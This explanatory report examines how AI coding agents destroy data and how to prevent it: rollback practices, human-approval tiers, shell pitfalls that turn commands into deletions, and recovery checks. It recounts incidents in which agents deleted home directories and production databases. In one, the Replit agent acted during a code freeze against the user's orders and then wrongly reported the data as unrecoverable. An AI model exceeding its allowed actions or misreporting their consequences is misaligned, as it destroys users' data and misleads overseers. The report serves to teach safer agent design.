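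In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part of a system, check the results and then extend it. This limits the damage only if the damage shows up in time. In February 2012, Google Music started using a rewritten program to purge tracks that users had deleted. The program removed descriptive data first, and when nothing seemed wrong, Google let it remove the audio too. A month later, a user complained about skipped tracks. The program had removed about 600,000 audio references that it should have kept, affecting 21,000 users. Google recalled more than 5,000 backup tapes, but about 161,000 of the tracks had never been backed up to tape. Most of those were store copies that Google could reinstate, and it instructed the affected users' devices to upload the rest again. Google now suggests an alarm that goes off when the overall deletion rate far exceeds its normal range, for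 example when it reaches ten times its 95th percentile.

A rollback plan is written before a change and explains how to undo it, so that nobody has to improvise late at night as GitLab's engineers did. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises teams to test their rollback procedures every quarter. However, *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on using AI in operations, points out that when dozens of changes follow one another quickly, rolling back may also remove bug fixes and security patches.

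### Replacing a database column in six steps

An expand-and-contract migration restructures a live database by adding the new form of the data before removing the old one. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) works through the example of a company that wants to replace the `Name` column in a table of users with `FirstName` and `LastName`.

| Step | What changes | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
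| 1. Add | The table gains two empty columns | Remove them |
| 2. Write to both | The application saves every new or changed name in the old and new columns | Return to the earlier application; `Name` is still correct |
| 3. Copy | A script fills in the new columns for existing users, a thousand rows at a time | Clear the new columns and copy again |
| 4. Switch reads | The application reads the new columns | Read `Name` again |
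| 5. Stop writing to the old column | The application saves names only in the new columns | Rebuild `Name` for everyone who joined or changed their name since, then switch back |
| 6. Drop | The team deletes `Name` | Restore a backup, or reconstruct the column from the new ones |

Through step 4, the team can easily go back because `Name` is complete and current. Going back becomes harder at step 5, when `Name` starts to go out of date, but the team can still repair the column because nothing has been deleted. Microsoft calls step 6 the irreversible one. After that step, the team needs a backup to recover anything the copying script lost. Names are difficult to split, and if the script dropped a suffix such as "Jr.", only the old column would still have it.

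Writing to both the old and new columns has to start before the copying. Otherwise, a user who changed their name between the two steps would have the new name in `Name` and the old one in the new columns. A small, unnoticed error in step 2 can also damage the data needed to reverse the change. For example, Microsoft's sample code builds `Name` from the two parts before it updates them. The parts are still empty for existing users at this stage, so if a team ran the code exactly as printed, the first change to such a user's name would leave `Name` blank. Comparing the columns before step 4 would reveal this.

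The wait before step 6 gives engineers time to find whatever still uses the old column. Reports, scheduled scripts and exports may read `Name` without appearing in the application's code. Microsoft recommends checking the database's record of recent queries and giving the owners of those programs time to change them. It advises against blocking access to the column to see what breaks, since that causes an outage. An agent that looked only at the application's code could easily conclude too soon that nobody needed the column.

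*Expand-and-contract migrations*, part of the documentation for the database tool Prisma, divides the pattern into a step that adds and copies and a later step that removes, which people can review separately. This suits agents well because they can do the first step and leave the removal for a later request.

### Which practices agents can follow

Agents can carry out parts of every practice, but most practices also depend on something that other people have to provide.

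| Practice | What an agent can do alone | What others must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Run it and check the list | Tools that support it |
| Tested restore | Restore a backup and compare the data | A separate place to restore to, and an owner for the backups |
| Soft deletion | Choose the trash over permanent deletion | A system that retains deleted data |
| Deletion protection | Leave it switched on | A setting that the agent can't switch off |
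| Two-person approval | Explain the change and wait | A reviewer who understands it |
| Staged rollout | Start small and check | Monitoring, and enough time for faults to appear |
| Rollback plan | Write and rehearse it | Someone able to use it if the agent fails |
| Separate test system | Work there first | Credentials that don't open production |

Agents may be better than people at tedious work such as testing recovery systems. Google observes that people lack the discipline to keep running these tests. An agent could run a trial restore every night, but it would need a safe place to do so, because restoring over live data is itself destructive.

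Approval is harder to transfer to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well when the stakes are high. Another agent is useful as a reviewer only if it is reasonably independent. Two copies of the same model reading the same notes could easily share a mistaken belief about which server they are on. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a rule at Google that keeps the agent writing code strictly isolated from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that one agent's bias doesn't affect the other. The six agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. This makes sense because an agent that is confident in a mistaken belief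 has no reason to ask for approval.

Some of the protection in these practices comes from human traits such as slowness. The Google Music recovery needed 5,475 separate restore requests, which would have taken more than three days to type at one a minute, so the engineers wrote a program to submit them. Deleting thousands of records by hand would be just as slow and would leave plenty of time to notice a mistake. Scripts had removed much of this protection before agents arrived, and GitLab's engineer lost 300 GB despite reacting within seconds. Agents also decide to run commands faster than people do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore require limits on how fast agents can act and automatic cutoffs for agents that run out of control. Retention periods shouldn't get shorter, because users will still take weeks to notice that something is missing.

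InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists fatigue among the causes of the GitLab.com accident. Agents don't get tired, which should help, but the people who review their requests do, and agents can produce far more requests than a colleague would. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals.

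Fear of blame probably makes engineers check twice before deleting something, but it can also make them hide mistakes. GitLab favored openness, publishing its working notes and streaming the recovery on YouTube. It later decided to leave engineers' names out of such notes. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so someone else has to answer for what it does. The six agencies tell organizations to assign responsibility for errors clearly.

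Agents most obviously lack an engineer's memory of past accidents. An engineer who has emptied the wrong server will probably check the server's name for years afterward. A language model's training data may include GitLab's accident, but the model won't have information about last month's near miss at the company where it is working unless the harness supplies it. Google has built a partial substitute, a system that reconstructs what human responders did in past incidents from their chat messages, notes and commands. Google uses these records to train and test its agents. However, the records can include only what people wrote down, and GitLab's instructions omitted the crucial fact about the copying program.

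### Guidance written for agents

Recent guidance for agents sorts actions by how reversible they are. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own. Medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default, which for a deletion would be to keep the data.

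The six agencies similarly recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a human to review the deletion of critical records, and they want systems to hold any request to delete logs until a human approves it. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches, and a malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

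Google requires any system that agents operate to support dry runs, and it gives agents their own identities instead of their developers' credentials. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's incident-response agent needs human approval for critical operations but can fix minor incidents alone. They report that the agent has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often its actions made things worse.

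The guidance differs on how much autonomy agents should have. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Google expects to relax human approval as its agents prove reliable, and recovery tools partly support that approach. When a coding agent from Replit deleted a database without permission in 2025, a spokesperson told IT Brew (2026) that saved checkpoints allowed the company to reverse the mistake.

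Sorting actions in advance also has a limit. InfoQ (2026), reporting on Google's use of agents during outages, notes that an action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. Emptying the data folder was a normal part of repairing GitLab's secondary server but a disaster on its primary. A rule based only on the command would have treated both cases the same.

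## Recognizing that an operation is destructive

To follow the default, an agent has to work out what a command will do to existing data before it runs the command. Sometimes the name makes this clear. `rm` removes files, `DROP TABLE` removes a database table and everything in it, and an HTTP `DELETE` request normally removes the resource at its address. A harness can search for these words. But people also lose a lot of data to commands whose names suggest copying, saving or stopping something.

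### Losses hidden behind harmless names

| Operation | Apparent purpose | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| `sort names.txt > names.txt` | Sort a list | The whole list |
| `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/` | Update a backup | Every file in the backup that is missing from `photos` |
| `docker compose down -v` | Shut down a group of programs | The data those programs stored |
| Editing one line of a Terraform file | Change a server's settings | The server and its disk |
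| A PUT request containing a new phone number | Correct one field | The other fields in the record |

The `>` sign sends a command's output to a file. If `sort` is told to write its output to the same file it reads, the file's contents are lost. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, empties the file before `sort` starts, so `sort` reads an empty list and writes an empty list. Sending the output to a new file avoids the problem.

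`rsync` with the `--delete` option makes the target match the source, which includes deleting any files the source doesn't have. If the source is a `photos/` folder stored on an external drive that isn't plugged in, the folder may appear empty, and the command would then delete every file in the backup.

Docker runs programs in containers, which people routinely delete and recreate. Data that should outlast a container goes into a volume. `docker compose down` removes the containers but keeps the named volumes, and adding `-v` removes those too.

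Terraform adjusts cloud servers to match a written description. Some properties can't be changed on an existing server, so when one of them is edited, Terraform destroys the server and creates a new one. Its preview marks these cases as replacements, but an agent that reads only the edited line will see an ordinary settings change.

A PUT request replaces a whole record with the contents of the request, while a PATCH request changes only the fields it names. If an agent uses PUT to send only a customer's new phone number, the customer's name and address may be erased. The agent can avoid this by fetching the record, changing the number and sending everything back, but that could overwrite an edit someone else made in the meantime. Many services let the agent attach a version marker so that the server refuses the update if the record has changed.

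An edit that looks safe can also include a destructive step. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes reports of a model that deleted and recreated a file when it couldn't apply a change to it. The result is correct if both steps finish, but the file is lost if the user interrupts the agent after the deletion.

A deletion can follow links between folders and remove files outside the folder it targets. A developer asked Claude Code to work on copies of a project and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live project. The agent's cleanup script had a safeguard against following links, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it didn't cover nested folders. The script removed 55,550 files in 103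 seconds, including 48,218 live files. These details come from the developer's own post, which has since been deleted.

For all of these operations, an agent learns more by checking what is already at the target than by reading the command's name, because an empty target has nothing to overwrite.

### The same command in a different setting

A shell rewrites a command before running it, so the program that deletes the files receives only the rewritten version. The shell replaces variables with their values, `~` with the user's home directory and `*` with the names of matching files, and it splits the text into separate arguments at spaces.

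In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, reports that the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments were project folders, but the shell expands `~` to the user's home directory. In another case, the agent mistakenly created a folder named `~`, then tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, which again meant the home directory. Quoting the `~` would have prevented the expansion. The agent was trying to delete only the stray folder, so intending to stay within scope was not enough to prevent the error.

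An empty variable can make a command delete far more than intended. The command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` clears a build folder if the variable holds that folder's path. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting from the root directory. Writing `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"` instead makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty.

Spaces in a path can make a command delete the wrong files because the shell treats them as separators. In Bash, a common shell, an unquoted variable that holds the path `/home/ana/Old Projects` becomes two targets, `/home/ana/Old` and `Projects`. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user describes asking Codex to move a project folder and then finding other files missing from the folder above it. The deletion command had nested quotation marks around a path with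 several spaces. The nesting probably broke the path into pieces, though the command alone doesn't make clear how the pieces led to those files. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* attributes the loss of a drive to a single misplaced backslash in a script meant to clear temporary Python folders.

Two names can also refer to the same place. In August 2026, a user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup on a Windows computer. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, where `/c/Users/` is another way to write `C:\Users\`. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the unfamiliar path for a misplaced backup and deleted the user's whole profile.

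The working directory matters whenever a command uses relative paths. `cd old-build; rm -rf *` is meant to enter a folder and empty it. If the folder doesn't exist, `cd` fails, and the shell still deletes the contents of the current folder. With `&&` in place of the semicolon, the deletion runs only if `cd` succeeds.

Sometimes even the fully expanded command doesn't reveal the danger, because the target is specified in a settings file or a stored credential. Automated tests often empty a database before they start, which is harmless on a test database but can be disastrous if the settings point to a production one. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran what it called "destructive integration tests." Before running such a test, an agent should look up the server's address and the database's name,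 which it can do without displaying the password.

### How the home-directory deletions of July 2026 happened

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. A few days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the cause in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The team had looked into a handful of reports and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine `HOME` to set up a temporary directory, and then mistakenly deleted the real home directory.

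`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Many programs read it to find the user's settings. Pointing it to a temporary folder during a test keeps the test away from the real settings, so the model may well have redefined it as a precaution.

Sottiaux's post identifies the mistake without listing the commands. The sequence below would produce it, for a user whose home directory is `/Users/ana`.

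| Command | What the shell does | Value of `HOME` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `HOME=$(mktemp -d) ./run-tests` | Creates a temporary folder and uses it as `HOME` for this one program | `/Users/ana` |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | Expands the variable and deletes `/Users/ana` | `/Users/ana`, which no longer exists |

A variable assignment written in front of a shell command applies only to that command. If a script sets `HOME=/tmp/test` this way to run its tests and then cleans up with `rm -rf "$HOME"` on the next line, `HOME` has its old value again and the cleanup deletes the real home directory. `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"` also deletes the real directory, because the shell expands `"$HOME"` before it applies the new value.

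The harness can introduce the same fault. An agent might run `export HOME=$(mktemp -d)` to point `HOME` at a temporary folder, then delete `"$HOME"` in a later tool call. That works if both calls share a shell. If the harness starts a new shell for each call, `HOME` has its original value in the second call, and the command targets the real home directory. The model's context still contains the earlier command that set `HOME` to the temporary folder.

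A safer version uses a separate name throughout:

- `WORK=$(mktemp -d)` creates the folder and stores its path.
- `HOME="$WORK" ./run-tests` runs the tests with the temporary home.
- `rm -rf "${WORK:?}"` deletes the temporary folder, or stops if the variable is empty.

If a cleanup command uses `WORK` to locate a temporary folder and a new shell loses that value, the command fails and leaves some clutter behind. If it uses `HOME` instead, the variable reverts to the user's home folder, so the cleanup targets the folder the user most needs to keep. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarizes a similar explanation given later, that Codex reused system variables for temporary cleanup. OpenAI's fixes include an instruction not to reuse them this way.

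In Shumer's case, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent expanded `HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. If the agent wrote out the full path, anyone who read the command before it ran could have recognized the home directory. With `rm -rf "$HOME"` at the end of a script, a reviewer would also need to know the variable's value at that point.

Sottiaux's explanation probably doesn't cover every report from that month. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* counted three separate incidents and found no confirmed common flaw. A wrong value of `HOME` doesn't by itself explain Lemos's lost production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said the model had finished his task correctly before it began a cleanup.

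Models from more than one company have made this mistake. In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clear out the temporary files that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would refuse dangerous targets by putting the home directory into a variable, which the safeguard correctly flagged. The test's own cleanup step then used the same variable and deleted the directory. Guillemot noted in *Bad news* (2026) that the script had not cleared `/tmp`, the folder he wanted to clear.

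In Guillemot's case, the agent checked the path in one step and deleted it in another without using the result of the check. A check protects data only if the deletion depends on it. An agent should therefore resolve the path immediately before deleting, confirm that it lies inside the intended temporary folder, and stop if it doesn't.

### Clues about unfamiliar tools

An agent will often have to use a tool it knows little about. The documentation is a good place to start, partly because the same option can mean different things in different programs. In many programs `-v` only makes the output more detailed, but in `docker compose down -v` it deletes volumes.

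*Look Before You Leap* (2026) automates part of this lookup. Its checker collects the options listed in a tool's help text and manual page, separately for each subcommand, and tests whether a proposed command is valid. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. This helps catch invented options, but the checker would also pass `rm -rf ~/`, which is valid. To judge a command's effect, the agent has to read the help text's description of each option.

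For web services, the HTTP method roughly indicates whether a request is destructive. GET should only read, DELETE should remove, and POST can do almost anything. The service's developers choose whether to follow these conventions. Some services use POST for every operation, including deletions, so the agent has to check the operation named in the request body.

A parameter with a name like `force`, `overwrite`, `purge` or `prune` is a good reason to stop and read what it does. In databases, `cascade` extends a deletion to records or objects that depend on the deleted one. Omitted parameters matter too, since a copying tool may overwrite existing files by default.

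Permission scopes, which list what a credential allows, can show that an operation isn't destructive. If a credential really permits only reading, no call made with it can delete a record. Knowing that a credential permits everything is little help in judging a particular call, and using one removes the protection that a narrower credential would have given.

A dry run is better evidence than any name because it shows the actual targets. When a shell command has no dry run, an agent can often print the expanded arguments first. For example, `printf '%s\n' tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` prints each path on its own line without touching the files. In the December case, the last line would have been the full path of the home directory. The agent has to run this in the same shell and folder as the deletion, or the paths may differ.

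### Labels that tools carry

The Model Context Protocol has four optional yes-or-no annotations for tools, one of which indicates whether a tool is destructive. The current specification sets a cautious default for each.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes things, can it delete or overwrite as well as add? | Yes |
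| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating the same call have no further effect? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside systems? | Yes |

An idempotent operation can still be destructive, though the word is easy to misread as "safe." *Annotations & input examples*, a page in the documentation for the web framework Nuxt, labels a tool that deletes user accounts as both destructive and idempotent. Deleting the same account twice does no more harm than deleting it once, but the account is gone after the first call. An agent can use the idempotent label to decide whether to retry a call after a lost connection, but not whether to make the call in the first place.

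Reviewers questioned the Model Context Protocol's annotations from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use an annotation it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification calls the annotations hints and lets each program decide how much weight to give them, based on what it knows about the server.

Labels from honest developers can also be missing or careless. Many tool servers have none. The protocol's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until olaservo's *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (merged May 2026) added the rest. Some software also reverses the defaults. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a toolkit from a Harvard laboratory, sets tools to read-only and non-destructive unless someone specifies otherwise. That may be reasonable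 for a collection of mostly database searches, but a "non-destructive" label may then be a default that nobody checked against the tool.

Even an accurate annotation describes the tool as a whole, but the risk depends on the specific call. A tool for saving files is additive when the file name is new and destructive when the name is already in use. A shell tool can do almost anything, so an accurate label would always be "destructive," even when the agent only lists a folder. A working group on the protocol is considering annotations that programs would evaluate at run time, which could address this. For now, a destructive label is a good reason to look closer, and a label of "harmless" is useful evidence only when the agent has grounds to trust the server and has checked the arguments.

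### Testing whether models predict effects

The closest benchmarks mostly measure skills related to recognizing destructive operations. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) checks whether two commands do the same thing by running both and having a language model evaluate the outputs. This method reaches the right verdict with a reported 95% confidence. It works well for commands that print an answer, but deletions usually print nothing, so `rm notes.txt` and `rm *.txt` can look identical unless the test also inspects the files.

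*QuoteBench* (2026) isolates quoting errors by keeping a correct program fixed and changing the route by which it reaches the shell. If a run fails, the command broke on the way. An agent that predicts a command's effect from the text it wrote may therefore be wrong about what the shell runs.

*CARE* (2026) addresses destructiveness more directly, with a checker that examines commands before they run. One of its tests took 65 dangerous Bash commands and repackaged them for three other shells. The checker detected 89% of them in Bash, all of them in zsh and dash, and 85% in BusyBox. In Bash, the parser failed on 11%, such as those with deeply nested substitutions, though the paper says that these were not silent misses. The sample is small, so the gap between Bash and zsh amounts to only seven commands. The test also measures a purpose-built checker, so it provides little evidence about whether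 an agent would have recognized the danger by itself.

None of these benchmarks requires a model to predict which data a command will change. In a direct test, the model would be given a command, the folder's contents, the working directory and the relevant variables, and would have to list every file that would disappear or change. Running the command in a disposable copy of the environment would supply the correct answer. Pairs of identical commands in different settings would be especially informative, because a model couldn't get both right just by recognizing `rm`.

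## Judging whether lost data can be recovered

An agent that knows which files a command will delete still has to judge whether anyone could recover them. It can't tell from the command alone, because recovery depends on which copies and logs exist, how long the system keeps them, and who has the right to restore from them. An agent usually sees only part of the system. For example, it may have a project folder and a database login, while the backups are in an account that only an administrator can open.

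Even closing a browser tab can permanently lose unsaved text, depending on the setup. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. In their tests, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, while Safari restored an empty box. All three lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. When the page saved every change locally, the full draft came back in all three browsers. The browsers ran under different conditions, so these results can't be used to rank them, but they show that an agent can't tell from the words "close tab" whether a half-written message will survive.

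### From the trash folder to the deleted volume

The table runs roughly from the easiest cases to the hardest.

| What happened | What can restore the data | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A file went to a trash folder | Moving it back | Someone emptied the trash, or the retention period ended |
| A program overwrote a file that has version history | Restoring the earlier version | The file never synced, or the service no longer keeps that version |
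| Someone dropped a database table with point-in-time recovery switched on | Rebuilding the database as it was just before the drop, then copying the table back | The logs don't go back far enough, or only an administrator can start the recovery |
| A shell command removed a file | A backup or disk snapshot, or failing that, disk recovery software | No backup exists, and new data has reused the space |
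| A program overwrote a file without version history | A copy somewhere else, such as the original photo on a camera | Often no other copy exists |
| Someone deleted a storage volume that also held its backups | A copy kept elsewhere, or help from the storage provider | The backups disappeared with the volume |

Point-in-time recovery combines a full copy of the database with a log of every later change. If the full copy dates from 02:00 and someone drops a table at 14:05, the database can replay the log up to 14:04. A model's training data may well show that a database product offers this feature, but it can't show whether the owner of a particular database switched it on or how many days of logs there are.

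Files removed by a shell command become harder to recover as time passes. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that an agent in Antigravity, Google's coding program, wiped personal folders through the command line, bypassing the Recycle Bin. The agent then advised turning the computer off at once, because Windows keeps writing temporary files that can overwrite the deleted ones. Nobody appears to have verified the report, but the advice is sound for a conventional hard disk. On a solid-state drive, shutting down may be too late, since many such drives erase freed space on their own. With either type, an agent that keeps working on the same disk can destroy files that were still recoverable.

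An overwritten file may be recoverable from a copy stored somewhere the agent has never seen. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the forum of the coding program Cursor, describes a rename script that overwrote 883 files. The user found no local snapshots, but a reply suggested checking cloud services, many of which keep old versions for 30 days, and the camera or phone the pictures came from.

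The last row of the table is the easiest to misjudge, because a backup program can report success every night while storing its copies on the same volume as the original data. This reportedly happened to the software company PocketOS.

### Believing that data is safe

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent pointed out it couldn't rename a folder from inside, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The `mkdir` command to create the folder apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the files disappeared.

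Gupta's published explanation depends on the two ways the Windows `move` command can treat a destination. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing by that name exists, `move` gives the file that name. With three files and a missing folder called `project`, the sequence would be as follows.

| Command | What `..\project` is afterwards | Contents that survive |
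|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of `a.txt` | a, b, c |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of `b.txt` | b, c |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of `c.txt` | c |

However many files there are, only the last one survives.

WinBuzzer repeated this explanation as fact, but it is doubtful. In his write-up, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, Gupta admits to "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and says he analyzed the commands with AI's help. The agent ran a single command, `move *`, on all the files. One commenter wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name and stops with an error. Another claimed that Windows creates the missing folder. A third noticed that the command output listed no file with the folder's name, although under this explanation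 the last surviving file should have been there.

Whether the files can be recovered also depends on which shell ran the command. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what it describes as a record of the full PowerShell conversation. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, when the destination folder is missing, the move command in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, renames the first item to the folder's name and then reports that the file already exists. If PowerShell ran the move, the other files would have stayed where they were.

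Gupta saw first-hand that his files were missing, but the overwriting is a reconstruction that the available accounts don't confirm. Overwriting is still a real danger in other settings. On Linux, `mv` refuses to move several files at once to a folder that doesn't exist, but a script that moves them one at a time overwrites each file with the next, normally without asking. The Cursor user's 883 files were probably overwritten in the same way. Bash stores the text that a pattern matched in a variable that zsh, another shell, leaves empty by default, so a script written for Bash but run in zsh could easily give many files the same name.

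Whatever `move` did on Gupta's computer, the agent ran it without confirming that the files' destination existed. Newer models still make this kind of mistake. The agent that deleted a Windows profile in August 2026 also treated the real data as safe elsewhere, because it misidentified the profile as a misplaced backup.

### Believing that data is lost

The opposite error occurred in the same month. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that when he asked about getting the data back, Replit assured him that its rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all database versions. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

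Lemkin's posts are the best evidence for this, and some press coverage differs from them. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually," which suggests more work than a rollback. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* stated that he could not roll back the changes, repeating the agent's false claim as fact. The same article reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company had backups. Masad also confirmed the deletion in his own post.

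The correct information was apparently available, since The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that says it includes "any database changes." The agent may have relied on how software usually works, because returning code to an earlier version normally leaves the database unchanged. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

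Wrongly reporting that data is lost does less damage than wrongly reporting that it is safe, but it still does harm. The user may stop looking while a retention period runs out, or spend days rebuilding records that a rollback would have restored in minutes. A later rollback may also remove new data entered during the rebuilding.

Once a deletion has happened, the cautious assumption therefore reverses, and an agent in doubt should assume that somebody might be able to restore the data. This keeps people searching and keeps the agent from overwriting what remains.

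### Where the mistaken beliefs come from

A command returns an exit code when it finishes, normally 0 for success and another number for failure. A failed `mkdir` normally prints an error message too. A model can use the code and message only if the harness includes them in the text sent to the model. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had seen coding tools omit whether a command failed, or cut its output so short that it was useless. An agent can also hide a failure from itself by running several commands together. In Bash, `mkdir project; mv notes.txt project` returns only the exit code of `mv`, even if `mkdir` failed.

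That second command would also succeed. Another commenter moved a single file to a nonexistent folder on Linux and got an exit code of 0, because the computer had validly renamed the file. Checking exit codes is therefore not enough. WinBuzzer blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, in which the agent looks at the result of a change before relying on it. In Gupta's case, the agent could have listed the new folder, moved one file into it and listed the folder again before moving the rest.

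General knowledge can mislead an agent about a particular system. SQL databases let a program group changes into a transaction and cancel them with `ROLLBACK`. A model that knows this might run a risky update, expecting to be able to undo it. When Waghmare and Sufi tried this with a tool for the small database SQLite, the tool made each update permanent before returning a result, so `ROLLBACK` had nothing to cancel.

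An agent's record of events can also stop matching what is on the disk. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the agent's context, which the harness can always restore to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which it can only partly reverse. If a user rewinds the conversation but not the files, the agent continues from a context in which the deleted files still exist, and it can correct this only by checking the disk again.

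No study was found that measures how accurately current models judge whether data can be recovered, so how often they make either error is unknown. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) comes closest. In its system, a model reads the documentation of the affected apps and sorts an agent's mistaken changes into those it can correct and those it can't. A change counts as uncorrectable if correcting it would require data that the agent can't access. This is the right criterion, but documentation can't show, for example, whether last night's backup ran.

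### Explanations after the event

After the files disappeared, Gupta's agent wrote a message that news coverage called a confession. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently," that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful, and that the result was an "irreversible failure." A language model produces an apology the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. When files are missing and the user is unhappy, it is likely to apologize and name a cause whether or not that cause is correct. The agent also wrote that it could not search outside the project directory, so it had no good basis for calling the loss irreversible.

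According to Tom's Hardware, the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had "destroyed all production data." This suggested that the data was gone for good, which turned out to be false when a rollback restored it. Nobody can check the claim that the agent panicked. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but the rating is generated text, like the rest of the agent's account, and doesn't measure the damage.

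Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether asking an agent for its reasons is ever useful. One argued that the model only plays the part of a person answering the question. Another replied that the model can at least reread the session, which is often too long for a person to read and which some programs don't show to users. A third suggested writing a fake session by hand and asking the model why it took those actions, and predicted that it would give motives for things it never did. These comments are anecdotal, but anyone can run the suggested test.

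An agent's explanation is most useful for finding log entries to check. If the agent claims that `mkdir` failed, the user can look up that command and its exit code, but no log entry can confirm a motive such as panic. Reasoning text that the harness saved before the deletion is somewhat better evidence than anything the agent wrote later, because the outcome couldn't have influenced it.

### Checking a copy before relying on it

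Suppose a user asks an agent to reset a database, and a project file mentions nightly backups. GitLab was also supposed to have daily backups, but its engineers found the backup storage empty. The agent should take four steps before deleting anything.

1. Name the copy. "There are backups" is not enough, but `/mnt/backup/app-monday.sql` is something the agent can examine.
2. Confirm its date and location. A file listing gives its size and when it last changed. A copy from 3:00 lacks everything that users entered after that.
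3. Confirm that it survives the planned action. The copy must not be on the volume the agent is about to delete, or in a synchronized folder that would repeat the deletion. It also has to last longer than the user is likely to take to notice a problem.
4. Restore a sample to a separate place, never over the live data, and compare it with the original.

Checking a random sample of files is more likely to reveal widespread damage to a backup than damage to a few files. If a fraction $p$ of the files in a large backup is damaged, a random sample of $n$ files contains no damaged files with probability of about $(1-p)^n$. For a sample of 20 files, that probability is about 12% if 10% of the files are damaged, but 82% if 1% are. The agent should compare every file with its backup copy if nobody could recreate the data.

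If any step fails, the agent should treat the data as unrecoverable and make its own copy or ask the user. Waghmare and Sufi build a similar rule into their system, which counts an edit as restorable only once the harness has confirmed a saved copy. In all their tests where saving failed, the edit did not go ahead.

In one database test, the undo command also preserved other people's later work, because it restored a row only if the row still held the value the agent had written.

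After a loss, the agent should stop writing to the affected disk or database and look for copies. Its report should separate what it has checked from what it couldn't check. For example, the agent might write that it found nothing in the trash or the project's backup folder, that it has no access to the user's cloud storage or the provider's snapshots, and that someone should check both before their retention periods end.

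## Removing things nobody asked to have removed

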